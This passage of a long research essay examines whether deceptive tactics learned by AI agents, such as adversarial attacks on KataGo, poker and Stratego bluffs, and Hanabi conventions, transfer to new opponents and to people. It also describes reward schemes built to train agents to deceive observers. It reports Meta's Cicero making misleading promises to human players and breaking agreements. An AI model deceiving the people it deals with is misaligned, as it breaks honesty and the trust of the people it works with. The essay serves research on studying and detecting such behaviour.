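Later defences stopped the known attackers but not new ones. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added positions from the ring attack to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. For the third, they built a new program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. They then trained new attackers against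 each defence.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra positions, December 2023 version | Getting KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Extra positions, May 2024 version | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, final attacker | A ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | A long ring | 512 | 81% |
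| Vision transformer | A ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

More search usually helps the defender. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games once its opponent used 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes another attack, on the December 2023 version, which won 65% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits and 27% when it used 65,536.

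Every attacker in the nine-round contest used some kind of ring. Each defender learned to beat the attackers it had met but was still vulnerable to the next variation, although human players would find all the variations about equally easy to handle.

### Conventions that strangers don't share

Agents can also become dependent on their training partners even when nothing malfunctions. When they learn together, they settle on meanings for their actions that a player who didn't train with them has no way to infer.

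The clearest measurements come from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They share a limited supply of hints about colour or number, and try to play the cards in order for a maximum of 25 points. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents separately with the same method, varying the random seed and some details of the network. They then paired agents from different training runs, a test known as cross-play. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 in cross-play. In one cross-play pair, an agent gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

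Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, shuffles the colours differently for each player during training. The game stays the same, but a convention that gives one colour a special meaning no longer works. Other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also had to predict which cards were playable.

Twenty members of a board game club also played with two of the bots. They averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play bot and 9.15 with a leading self-play bot. The self-play bot had earlier scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random seed, so that test greatly overstated how well it would do with people. The players were not experts and surely lost some points through their own mistakes, but the other-play bot did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) found a similar decline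 for other-play agents, from 23.98 points among themselves to 17.36 with separately trained agents and 12.18 with Clone Bot, a program that imitates human play. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines whether agents that differ only by seed are different enough for such tests.

A liar can depend on a convention too. Suppose the majority players in the six-player game have learned to recognise each other by praising whoever sits on their left. A hidden player who trained with them could learn to give the same praise and pass as innocent. This would be false signalling, but it wouldn't work on people, who don't know the convention. Ordinary language reduces this problem, since a false accusation in English uses words that strangers already understand.

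Hanabi probably exaggerates how much a deceiver would lose, because the players can't score without coordinating. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, compared games that need different amounts of coordination. They trained pairs of agents several times, changing only the random seed, then swapped partners and calculated what they call joint-policy correlation:

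loss with strangers = (average score with training partners − average score with strangers) ÷ average score with training partners

In a game of laser tag on a small map, the averages were 30.44 and 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On two larger maps, where the players saw less of their surroundings, the losses were 62.5% and 71.7%. In an apple-collecting game, where the players don't need to coordinate, the loss was 0.3%.

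The score in this formula adds both players' points together. In a game that one side wins and the other loses, that total never changes, so a test of deception has to track one side's results. The table below tracks the hidden side's results, using invented numbers. Each agent played the hidden side in training, against the frozen majority team with the same letter. Before training, every agent won 50 of every 100 games against every team.

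| Wins in 100 games | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 76 | 51 | 50 |
| Agent B | 70 | 74 | 69 |
| Agent C | 50 | 70 | 75 |

The agents average 75 wins against their training opponents and 60 against opponents they did not train with. Lanctot and colleagues' formula gives a loss of 20%, which looks small because the formula counts the 50 games that an untrained agent would win anyway. The retained gain excludes those games and is (60 − 50)/(75 − 50), or 0.4.

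Neither average describes the agents well. Agent A keeps about 0.02 of its gain and agent B about 0.81. Agent C keeps 0.8 of its gain against team B but none against team A, perhaps because teams B and C share a flaw. A researcher who tested agent C only on team B would conclude that it had a general skill. Each column averages about 65, so the differences aren't due to one team being easier to beat than the others.

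### Whether exploits like these are deception

The runner may not have been deceived. The masking test shows that the attacker won through what the runner saw, but not that the runner believed anything false. The phrase agent and the accusing agent would also lose their advantage if their opponents couldn't hear them. Gleave and colleagues found that the attackers caused highly unusual activity in their victims' networks, which fits a malfunction at least as well as a mistaken belief.

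KataGo is a better candidate for having a false belief because it calculates its chance of winning. In a sample of games against the passing attacker, it estimated that chance at above 99.5% after its last move, when the true figure was 1.2%. Passing would have been reasonable if the estimate had been right, so this looks like a false belief by the criterion Starace and colleagues adopt. But every stone was in plain view, and the novice who beat the attacker had no trouble with the same kind of position. So an attacker can cause a false belief while relying entirely on a flaw that people don't have.

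Victims may also be more vulnerable when the attacker controls more of what they observe. Gleave and colleagues' method worked much less well when the sumo wrestlers had four-legged bodies, whose joint positions took 15 numbers to describe instead of 24. They take this as support for the idea, though four-legged wrestlers may simply be harder to topple. If they are right, free conversation should offer many more opportunities for peculiar exploits than a game in which players can only bid or raise.

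### What changes when the opponent adapts

These attackers had an advantage over agents in self-play, because their victims couldn't learn from losing. KataGo seems to have lost some of its blind spots through self-play. About a quarter of the way through its training, KataGo without search lost every game to a program that placed stones at random. Against the later version, the most successful simple attack won 45% of games when KataGo played black without search, and no simple attack worked well once it searched even a little. Wang and colleagues expected self-play to have removed the easily discovered flaws, which is one reason their attackers had to look for stranger ones. *SPIRAL* (2025) reports that language models trained on two-player games against a fixed opponent learned to exploit its unchanging strategies, whereas models trained through self-play kept improving.

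An adapting opponent can also push an attacker towards tactics that are less specific to one opponent. When Gleave and colleagues trained the runner against the flailing attacker, the attacker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. They then trained a new attacker against the improved runner, and it learned to trip the runner by lying on the ground. This new attacker also beat the original runner. Tripping presumably works on more runners than flailing does.

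But training can't correct a mistake that never leads to a lost game. Ring-shaped groups are rare in normal Go. If both copies of a program misjudge them, neither learns to use them as traps, and neither loses games by overlooking the danger. Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer learned only from its own games and still had the flaw, so they consider self-play a likely cause, although they can't rule out a more general limitation of deep learning.

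*Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) suggests another reason for such gaps. Self-play relies on the assumption that a player who can beat a strong opponent can also beat weaker ones. The robots' results were more like rock-paper-scissors. The attacker beat the normal runner and lost to the masked one, yet the normal runner did better than the masked one against ordinary blockers. In games like these, a player at equilibrium can't be exploited, but neither the robots nor KataGo had reached equilibrium.

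Surviving self-play therefore doesn't prove that a deceptive tactic is general. If the hidden-side copy finds a flaw that the majority-side copies can't fully correct, it can keep exploiting that flaw in new forms, as the Go attackers did with their rings for nine rounds. If it never finds the flaw, an attacker that later trains against a frozen copy still might.

Variety among the training opponents changes the incentive more directly. Suppose the agent whose nonsense wins 80% of games and whose accusations win 70% now trains against ten different frozen teams. If the nonsense disrupts only one team and does no better than a denial against the rest, it wins 53% of games on average, so accusations that still win 70% against every team become the better tactic. Even two teams would be enough to make accusations better, since the nonsense would then average 65%. Lanctot and colleagues trained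 each agent against a mixture of policies, which greatly reduced the losses with strangers in laser tag, to between 5.5% and 15%.

That calculation assumes the agent can't tell the teams apart. If it can, varied training rewards it for matching its tactic to the team, much as the prosecutor gained by identifying the judge. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacking model against a diverse population of defending models so that it would probe each one for weaknesses. The attacker also succeeded against defenders it had not trained on. In the six-player game, such an agent might use the quiet lamp only against the one team it confuses and accuse somebody when it faces any other. People would face only the accusations, unless the agent mistook them for that team.

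## Bluffs learned in self-play and used against people

Training against varied opponents makes an agent less likely to learn a trick that works on only one of them. The protection is stronger in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. An agent that plays an equilibrium policy in such a game is guaranteed at least a certain average score against any opponent, including people it has never played.

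Suppose two policies are at equilibrium in a game where one player's losses are the other's gains, and the first player averages *v* points a game. No new opponent can make the first player's policy average less than *v*. Such an opponent would score more than the second player does, so the second player could gain by copying it, but at equilibrium neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Game theorists call *v* the value of the game and this result the minimax guarantee. If the players alternate seats, any advantage of one seat cancels out, so an equilibrium policy at worst breaks even on average.

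### Bluffing with three cards

Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is small enough to work out by hand. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put 1 chip in the pot and take a card, and nobody sees the third card. The first player then either checks, which means passing, or bets 1 more chip.

- After a bet, the second player either folds and gives up the pot, or calls by adding a chip, in which case the higher card wins.
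- After a check, the second player can also check, and the higher card wins. Or the second player can bet, and the first player must fold or call.

The loser of a hand therefore loses 2 chips if someone called a bet and 1 chip otherwise.

The first player has a whole family of equilibrium policies, one for each number α between 0 and 1/3:

- With the jack, bet with probability α. Otherwise check, and fold to a bet.
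- With the queen, check, and call a bet with probability α + 1/3.
- With the king, bet with probability 3α. Otherwise check, and call a bet.

The second player in Kuhn poker has only one equilibrium strategy. With the king, the player always bets or calls. With the queen, the player checks if possible and calls a bet a third of the time. With the jack, the player folds to a bet, but bets a third of the time after a check.

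Consider a second player who holds the queen and faces a bet. The first player must have the jack or the king, which were equally likely before the bet. The king bets three times as often, so:

probability of a bluff = α ÷ (α + 3α) = 1/4

Folding loses 1 chip. Calling wins 2 chips a quarter of the time and loses 2 chips the rest of the time, which averages 2/4 − 6/4 = −1. Both choices lose 1 chip on average, so the second player can't improve by calling more or less often.

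The bluffer is in a similar position. Half the time, the second player has the king and calls. The other half, the second player has the queen and calls a third of the time. Two thirds of bluffs therefore lose 2 chips and one third win 1 chip, for an average of −1. The jack also loses 1 chip by checking and folding, so against this opponent bluffing gains nothing on the hands where it happens. It helps the first player on hands with the king, because the opponent can't safely fold every queen.

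The table shows the first player's average winnings in chips over 1,800 hands when that player bluffs too much or too little. The first player always bets the king, and the second player follows the equilibrium except when holding the queen and facing a bet.

| First player's bets with the jack | Queen always folds | Queen calls a third of the time | Queen always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every time | +100 | −100 | −500 |
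| A third of the time (equilibrium) | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Never | −200 | −100 | +100 |

Training against a frozen opponent that folds every queen would teach an agent to bluff with every jack. Compared with the equilibrium policy, this gains 200 chips against that opponent but loses 400 against one that always calls, so the retained gain is −2. The equilibrium policy scores the same against all three opponents. It loses 100 chips only because going first is a disadvantage in this game, and it would win them back if it went second.

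The guarantee is a minimum, and opponents who make outright mistakes do worse. Someone who calls a bet with the jack, which can't win, wastes a chip each time. Over 1,800 hands they lose 300 chips this way, which turns the first player's loss of 100 into a gain of 200. An equilibrium policy can therefore profit from people's mistakes without predicting them.

The equilibrium opponent's beliefs are correct on average. A player who holds the queen and sees a bet puts the chance of a bluff at 1/4, and a quarter of those bets are bluffs. The bluff works by concealing the bettor's card, since the bet looks the same whichever card they hold. The prosecutor's "guilty" reports worked on a Bayesian judge in the same way. People who don't know how often the agent bluffs may well form false beliefs, but the guarantee doesn't depend on their doing so.

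The first player can avoid bluffing by setting α to 0, so that it never opens with a bet, and still lose only 100 chips. But the second player has to bluff, since its only equilibrium policy is to bet with a third of its jacks after a check.

### How self-play finds the right rate

Suppose an agent in self-play never bets with the jack. Its copy learns to fold queens to a bet. Betting the jack then becomes profitable, so the agent starts to bluff. The copy learns to call, bluffing loses money, and the agent stops, which starts the cycle again.

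Poker programs escape this cycle by averaging their policies. Brown and Sandholm (2017) built Libratus, a program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, with a form of counterfactual regret minimisation. After a simulated hand, the program calculates how much better each alternative to its decisions would have done. It adds the difference to a running total for that alternative, called its regret, and chooses actions with higher regret more often in later hands. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of all the policies used during training approaches an equilibrium.

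DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego, damps the cycle instead. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) explains that training adjusts the reward to discourage the policy from moving far from a reference policy. The policy then settles at one point, which becomes the next reference. Repeating this process leads towards an equilibrium.

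### Two-player matches against people

Several systems trained this way have since played strong human players. In Stratego, each side secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. DeepNash played Stratego at expert level, and *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger program, Ataraxos. *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) presents Solly, the Liar's Poker agent. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes the most recent system, which plays Generals.io, an online strategy game with hidden information, and was trained with wins and losses as the only reward.

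| System | Human opponents | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus | Four specialist professionals | 120,000 hands | Won 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands |
| DeepNash | Ranked players on the Gravon website | 50 | 42 wins |
| Ataraxos | Pim Niemeijer, four-time world champion | 20 | 15 wins, 4 draws, 1 loss |
| Ataraxos | People attending the world championship | 40 | 38 wins, 2 losses |
| Solly, 3-digit hands | Five elite players | 100 hands | Won 48% |
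| Solly, 5-digit hands | Five elite players | 100 hands | Won 55% |
| Generals.io agent | The two strongest players | 256 and 50 | 189–67 and 32–18 |

(A big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes of a poker game.)

None of these systems learned its policy from records of human play, although two had some human help. Each night of its 20-day match, Libratus picked bet sizes that its opponents had used often and that its own strategy covered poorly, then calculated responses to them. Brown and Sandholm point out that these repairs work against any opponent, and that the program made almost no attempt to exploit the people it was playing. Vincent de Boer, a former three-time world champion, looked for weaknesses in successive versions of DeepNash so that its developers could improve it.

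Win rates can't show how much bluffing contributed, because they measure the whole policy, but Perolat and colleagues describe particular bluffs that worked on people. In one game, DeepNash chased an opponent's 8 with a scout, one of the weakest pieces, as a player might do with the 10, the strongest piece. The opponent brought up a spy, which can capture a 10 but little else, and lost it to the scout. In another game, DeepNash moved its real 10 in a way that made it look weak, and the opponent attacked it with an 8. DeepNash made both bluffs without explicitly calculating what its opponent believed.

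Ataraxos estimates its opponent's hidden pieces, but it learned to do so from self-play games. Against a person, it makes these estimates as though a copy of itself had placed and moved the pieces. Its developers added some random disruption during training to help the estimates stay accurate against people, who play very differently, but gave it no examples of human play.

The match with Niemeijer was a good test of whether this mattered. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned $100 for each win. Sokota and colleagues also tested a version for Barrage Stratego, a shorter game that calls for more bluffing. That version won all four of its 50-game series against three two-time world champions.

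Solly's two-player results are much closer, within about one standard error of breaking even. This suggests that Solly was roughly as good as its opponents, who had played for high stakes on Wall Street in the 1980s and 1990s, but doesn't establish that it was better.

Real systems only approximate an equilibrium, and some are far from it. Dewey and colleagues trained an agent to beat a frozen copy of Solly, and it won 56% of 1,000 hands. The gap was even larger in *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players fight for control of Europe. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, DORA, through self-play on a two-player version. DORA scored 78%, after a correction for luck, over 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it as much as they liked. But an agent trained to exploit DORA beat it 90.5% of the time.

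DORA's policy was far from unbeatable, so its success against people can't have come from the minimax guarantee. Its human opponents hadn't found the weaknesses that a dedicated attacker could. People do sometimes find an AI's weaknesses. Top players of the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II lost to early AIs but later learned to beat them. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* suggests that this may be because the training methods were not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

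### Poker with more than two players

The proof of the guarantee fails with three players, because one opponent's gain can come at another's expense. In a three-player version of Kuhn poker, the second player can shift winnings between the other two by changing its policy, while its own average winnings stay the same and all three remain at equilibrium. The first player's equilibrium policy therefore does not ensure a fixed score.

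Players may also choose different equilibria. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which players choose points on a ring and want to be as far from each other as possible. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, wherever it sits on the ring. If each player picks a different arrangement, two of them may end up next to each other. Choosing different equilibria isn't a problem in a two-player zero-sum game, because policies taken from two different equilibria always form another equilibrium.

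Even so, self-play produced Pluribus, a winning program for six-player poker that started from random play and used no human data. During play, it works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, adjusts these choices so that its actions don't give away too much about its cards, and then plays the action for the hand it has. It doesn't adapt its strategy to its opponents' habits.

Pluribus played 10,000 hands at tables with five professionals and won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost an average of 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5. The first result is more relevant to transfer because all five opponents were human. The professionals in that experiment knew which alias belonged to which opponent and could study each one's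 habits for 12 days, but Pluribus's results held fairly steady.

Texas hold'em may be an easy case because, as Dewey and colleagues note, most players fold early, which often leaves only two in the hand. In Liar's Poker, everyone stays in. Players hold hidden digits and take turns making higher claims about how many times some digit appears across all the hands, until everyone else challenges the latest claim. The player who made it can then let it stand or, once only, replace it with a higher one.

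In 100 three-player hands against two people at a time, Solly won 54% and finished ahead, but chance could easily explain the margin (p = 0.27). It made a second claim in about 33% of hands, often as a bluff, compared with about 8% for each person. The people had long considered such frequent second claims a mistake, so Solly evidently did not learn to make them by copying experts. The sample is too small to show whether the frequent second claims helped.

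In a preliminary test, Solly played against two copies of OpenAI's o3 model, which based their bids on their own digits and assumed that nobody was bluffing. One copy gained 15 points per 100 rounds, the other lost 12, and Solly lost 3. The winning copy gained mainly because it could learn about the other copy's digits from that copy's bids, although the two had not agreed to cooperate.

### When players need allies

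Poker players compete alone, but players in the full seven-player version of Diplomacy need each other's help to make much progress. Each unit can attack, defend or support another unit's move, and all players reveal their orders at once. A support order works only if it exactly matches the move it is meant to support.

Suppose two neighbours want to attack a third. They succeed if the western one attacks while the eastern one supports, or the other way round. Each arrangement is an equilibrium, because the attack fails if either player switches roles alone. But if an eastern player used to the first arrangement joins a group that follows the second, they will support an attack that never comes. When playing with strangers, knowing their convention can matter more than playing well under a different one.

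Bakhtin and colleagues found this when they trained DORA on no-press Diplomacy, the version of the seven-player game without conversation. They compared DORA with SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games, and with a new agent that began with networks trained on human games and then improved through self-play. Each test put one player of one type against six of another, so a player as good as the others would score about 14.3%.

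| Single player | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-initialised agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-initialised agent | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA dominates when the table is full of its own copies but is below average among SearchBots. Two separately trained versions of DORA also did badly with each other. A single copy of one version playing with six copies of the other scored 3.2% in one pairing and 7.5% in the reverse. As with the Hanabi players, each training run seems to have settled on its own conventions.

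The human-initialised agent did far better among SearchBots. Its newer kind of network explains little of the difference, since SearchBot retrained with the same kind scored only 13.9%. For the most successful version, the researchers kept the network that proposed moves during training games fixed, so in self-play the agent could choose only among moves that a model of human players rated as reasonable.

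SearchBots are not people, and a person might adapt to a strange ally better than a program would. A later agent, Diplodocus, did play people. To train it, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, rewarded good results but penalised departures from a policy that imitated people:

objective = expected score − λ × distance from the human-like policy

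The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. At 0 the agent tries only to maximize its score, and at very high values it just imitates people. The same training produced a model of how people play. Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Both averaged higher scores than every person who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third on a standard rating system.

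Nobody has run the matching experiment with DORA among people in seven-player Diplomacy, so it is uncertain how much human data helps. But there is a clear reason for deception in the game to depend on such data. To gain from betraying another player, an agent must first get that player to treat it as an ally. If the agent's friendly moves follow a convention that people don't recognise, they have no reason to trust it or to leave a border undefended.

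### Cicero's promises

Cicero, Meta's agent for the version of Diplomacy in which players talk to each other, could make offers in ordinary English. Meta said it had trained Cicero to be "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked to and that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" them. Cicero's developers selected more truthful messages from the human games they used for training, and they trained the agent to send messages that matched the moves it expected to make.

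Park and colleagues read the game records and disagreed. Besides the false promise to defend England, they describe a game in which Cicero agreed with England to keep troops out of an area, but soon proposed a joint attack on England to Germany. In another game, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the player asked why, Cicero said it had expected Russia to betray it first.

Under Meta's method, a message can match Cicero's plans when it is sent and become false when those plans change. This could explain the broken agreements, but it doesn't explain the promise to defend England well, because Cicero had already arranged the attack with Germany. The order of the messages strongly suggests that the promise was misleading from the start, although we can't tell from it which moves Cicero's planning system was predicting at that moment.

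In another of Park and colleagues' examples, Cicero told a player after a 10-minute breakdown that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. They suggest that this may have made people trust it more, but the excuse probably has a simpler cause. A model trained on human chat could make such an excuse just because people do, even if it had no effect on the model's chances of winning.

Since Cicero learned to converse from human games, all of this is weak evidence about deception learned against AI.

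### The rules a bluff depends on

The poker and Stratego results are better evidence. They show that an agent can learn to bluff by playing copies of itself and then bluff people successfully, without any model of how people think. But the bluffing it learns is closely tied to the rules of the game.

Even the correct rate of bluffing depends on the stakes. If players bet *b* chips in Kuhn poker instead of 1, the share of bets that must be bluffs to leave the queen indifferent is:

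bluff share = b ÷ (2 + 2b)

For a bet of 1 chip this gives 1/4, and for a bet of 2 chips it gives 1/3. An agent that kept to 1/4 after the bet doubled would bluff too little. Its opponent could fold every queen and lose 1 chip each time, instead of calling and losing 1.5 on average.

Unfamiliar moves make a program easier to beat even if the stakes stay the same. Libratus and Pluribus had planned for only a few of the many bet sizes that people could choose. In an experiment on a small poker game, Brown and Sandholm left one of three bet sizes out of a program's plans and let its opponent use that size. One version treated the unfamiliar bet as the nearest familiar one. Another calculated a new response during play, and a perfect opponent could win less than a tenth as much against it. This calculation is possible because poker's rules specify what can happen after any bet and what each outcome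 pays.

Outside a game there are no such rules. A fraudster's target can ask an unexpected question, call a friend or walk away, and nothing specifies in advance what each of these is worth.

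## Whether trained agents track what their opponents believe

An agent can deceive a target by tracking what the target believes, or just by learning which answers have worked after which questions. As long as the questions are familiar, the two kinds of agent may behave alike and win equally often. When the target asks an unexpected question, only the first kind can work out which answer would protect the lie.

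An agent can bluff opponents it has never played before without explicitly tracking their beliefs, as DeepNash did in Stratego. But where no rules limit what a target can do, tracking beliefs is the most obvious way for a deceptive skill to carry over to new targets, so it matters whether agents learn to do this in training.

### Apes that mislead

Animal psychologists faced this problem in the 1970s. *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* (Heyes, 1998) reviews an experiment by Guy Woodruff and David Premack in which a chimpanzee watched someone hide food in a container it couldn't reach. A trainer then searched whichever container the chimpanzee seemed to indicate. A trainer dressed in green handed over any food he found, but when the trainer wore white, the chimpanzee got a reward only if he searched the wrong container. After 120 trials, all four chimpanzees tested reliably directed the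 green trainer to the food and the white trainer to an empty container.

The chimpanzees may have been trying to give a trainer dressed in white a false belief, or they may have learned that indicating an empty container earned a reward when the trainer wore white. Both explanations fit the results, and the chimpanzees learned from reward, much as an AI agent does.

Observations from the wild are even harder to interpret. Heyes discusses a female baboon who groomed a male until he lolled back, then snatched the antelope carcass he had been guarding. She may have planned to mislead him, she may have learned from grabbing food from many baboons that it worked when they were lying down, or her timing may have been a coincidence.

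Some researchers doubt that the usual experiments can settle the question. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, accept that chimpanzees form concepts about regularities in behaviour, but argue that crediting them with ideas about mental states explains nothing more. Penn and Povinelli later took a similar position. A rule about behaviour can imitate almost any inference about belief. Heyes (2014), in *Animal mindreading*, gives an example from the psychologist Josef Perner: someone who sees an object put in one place, and doesn't see it moved, will look for it there. An animal with this rule would correctly predict the behaviour of someone with a false belief, without having any concept of belief.

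### Situations in which the two accounts disagree

Heyes recommends putting the animal in a new situation where the two accounts predict different results. The accusing agent could be tested the same way. Suppose that in all its training games, the player nobody could vouch for was also the quietest. The agent might have learned to accuse whoever the others are unsure about, or just to accuse whoever is quiet. Experimenters could distinguish these by running a new game in which they publicly reveal that the quiet player is innocent. An agent that tracks beliefs would accuse somebody else, while an agent that relies on quietness would still accuse the quiet player and probably draw suspicion to itself.

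Such tests can mislead if the subject learns during them. In an experiment by Daniel Povinelli and colleagues, one trainer, the Knower, hid food while another, the Guesser, was out of the room. Each then pointed to a container. Two of the four chimpanzees learned to follow the Knower. The experimenters then kept both trainers in the room but put a paper bag over the Guesser's head. The chimpanzees still preferred the Knower across 30 trials, but they did no better than chance in the first five. They had therefore probably learned a second cue, to avoid the person with the bag, rather than understood that the Guesser couldn't see. An AI agent with a fixed network can't adjust its weights during a test, but a language model can pick up a pattern from earlier rounds of the same conversation. The first few rounds against a new opponent are therefore the most informative.

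Heyes favours a stricter design, the goggles test, and describes a version for ravens. Each bird first learns by experience that it can see through a red-bordered screen but not a blue-bordered one. From across the enclosure, the screens look identical except for their borders. The bird then watches a rival behind one of the screens while someone hides food. It has never seen how a rival behaves behind either screen, so it can't have learned a rule linking border colour to the rival's behaviour. If it treats a rival behind the red screen, but not one behind the blue, as knowing where the food is, it has apparently used its own experience to work out what the rival could see.

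Perner and the philosopher Robert Lurz suggest that an animal could pass even this test by using a rule such as "others act appropriately towards things on the far side of transparent objects". Heyes grants that this is possible, but replies that an alternative explanation deserves weight only if there is independent evidence that animals think that way, because otherwise anyone with enough imagination could explain away any result. Whiten (1998), in *Triangulation, intervening variables, and experience projection*, objects instead that the test covers only one kind of mindreading, so an animal that fails it might still understand others in some other way.

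Kano and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self experience to anticipate*, report that apes use their own experience to infer what others can see, while *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access* reports that dogs do not. Povinelli still holds that all current results can be explained by assuming that animals represent only things they can perceive. Andrews thinks that the experiment Povinelli and Vonk proposed is open to their own criticism, and would rather test whether animals look for explanations when somebody behaves strangely.

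Heyes complains that field reports of deception give no information about what the animal had learned before. Researchers who study AI agents can avoid this problem by keeping every training game. They can check which cues went with which rewards, then build a test in which relying on those cues leads to the wrong choice.

### A reward for lowering an observer's belief

*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) put the target's belief into the reward, using a method called Bayesian belief manipulation. The agents played a game in which four blue soldiers try to drag a general to the edge of a map, one red soldier tries to find and shoot the general, and one green lumberjack collects wood. Red can see which team nearby players belong to, but blue and green can't. Players can't talk, only move and shoot, so blue and green have only these actions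 as evidence of other players' roles.

Whenever the red player acts, the method estimates how much the action would change an observer's belief in that player's true role:

ρ = probability of the action in the true role ÷ average probability of the action across all roles

The average weights each role by the probability the observer already assigned to it. After the action, the observer's probability for the true role is ρ times what it was before. The agent receives a bonus of −log ρ, which is positive when the action makes the true role seem less likely.

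Suppose an observer thinks a player is equally likely to be red or green, and the player is in fact red. In this situation, red players walk towards the trees 20% of the time and green players 60% of the time. If the player walks towards the trees:

- The average probability of the action is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4.
- ρ is 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5, so the observer's belief that the player is red falls from 0.5 to 0.25.
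- The bonus is −log 0.5, or about 0.69.

If the player walks anywhere else, ρ is 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.33. The observer's belief that the player is red rises to 0.67, and the player loses about 0.29.

A red player who walks towards the trees 20% of the time therefore loses about 0.09 per move on average. It can do much better by walking towards them every time, but only while the observer still thinks red players rarely do so. Once the observer has learned the new habit, ρ is 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 and the player loses about 0.22 with each walk. Against an observer who knows the player's policy and sees what it sees, the player's best option is to copy green's 60% exactly, for an average gain of zero. As with any Bayesian target, deception helps the player on average only when the observer is wrong about the player's behaviour or about what the player has seen.

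The same action can mean different things depending on what the player has seen. A shot toward the general gives red away if blue knows that red can see the general, but it may reveal little if blue doesn't know the general is there. To calculate ρ, the agent therefore needs to estimate what blue thinks red would do in the situation blue thinks red is in.

Aitchison and colleagues gave each agent a second network, the deception module, to estimate the other agents' predictions. They call these estimates inverse predictions. They trained the module by comparing its estimates with the other agents' actual predictions, which would not be available if the others were people. The method also assumes that observers update by Bayes' rule and know how each role behaves. They partly relaxed the second assumption, but training still required access to every player's current policy.

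The deception module is discarded after training, leaving an ordinary network that chooses actions based on what the agent has observed. That network may have learned to represent what its opponent believes, or it may have learned only which movements earned a bonus in which circumstances. Using a reward based on beliefs doesn't establish which of these it learned.

Aitchison and colleagues trained four sets of agents with the bonus for red and four without it. Blue players who faced deceptive reds gave other players' true roles an average probability of 0.617, compared with 0.707 for those who faced ordinary reds. A blue player who used only the number of players on each team would average 0.659. Aitchison and colleagues conclude that the deceivers left blue worse informed than if it had seen nothing of the game. But the 95% confidence interval is 0.617 ± 0.08, so the true average could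 be above 0.659.

If the shortfall is real, blue must have misread the evidence, since a well-informed Bayesian would have done at least as well on average as someone who only counted. Blue's networks could easily have been out of date, because they were still learning while red's behaviour kept changing.

The effect on the game was small. Red's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, on a scale where a loss is −10 and a win is 10. If every game had ended in a win or a loss, red's win rate would have risen from about 6% to about 14%. Red can hide better and still lose because it also has to find the general.

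These results provide little evidence about whether red can deceive opponents it didn't train against. Aitchison and colleagues measured blue's beliefs during training, so red was distorting the beliefs of players it was learning against. They measured scores against opponents from all eight training runs, including red's own. Most of those opponents were new to any particular red player, but they had the same kind of network and had learned the same game by the same method. The published scores combine all the opponents, so readers can't calculate how much of its gain red kept against new ones.

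Without the bonus, red did not learn to hide its role. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception may be less useful to red than they expected, or just hard to learn. Green did learn to hide its role, although it never received a bonus for doing so. They suspect this happened because red had begun to imitate green, which made blue hostile to anyone who looked green. If so, green learned to deceive blue in response to that hostility, which it could have done without representing blue's beliefs.

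### Being hard to predict

Another way to train deception is to penalise an agent for being predictable. Shymanski, Nivison and Sen (2026), in *Surrogate-Augmented Deception in Reinforcement Learning (SAD-RL)*, fit a simple model, called a surrogate, to the agent's actions after every training game. The more accurately the surrogate predicts the agent's other actions in that game, the less reward the agent gets:

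reward = [(1 − λ) × result + λ × (1 − 2 × accuracy)] × time left

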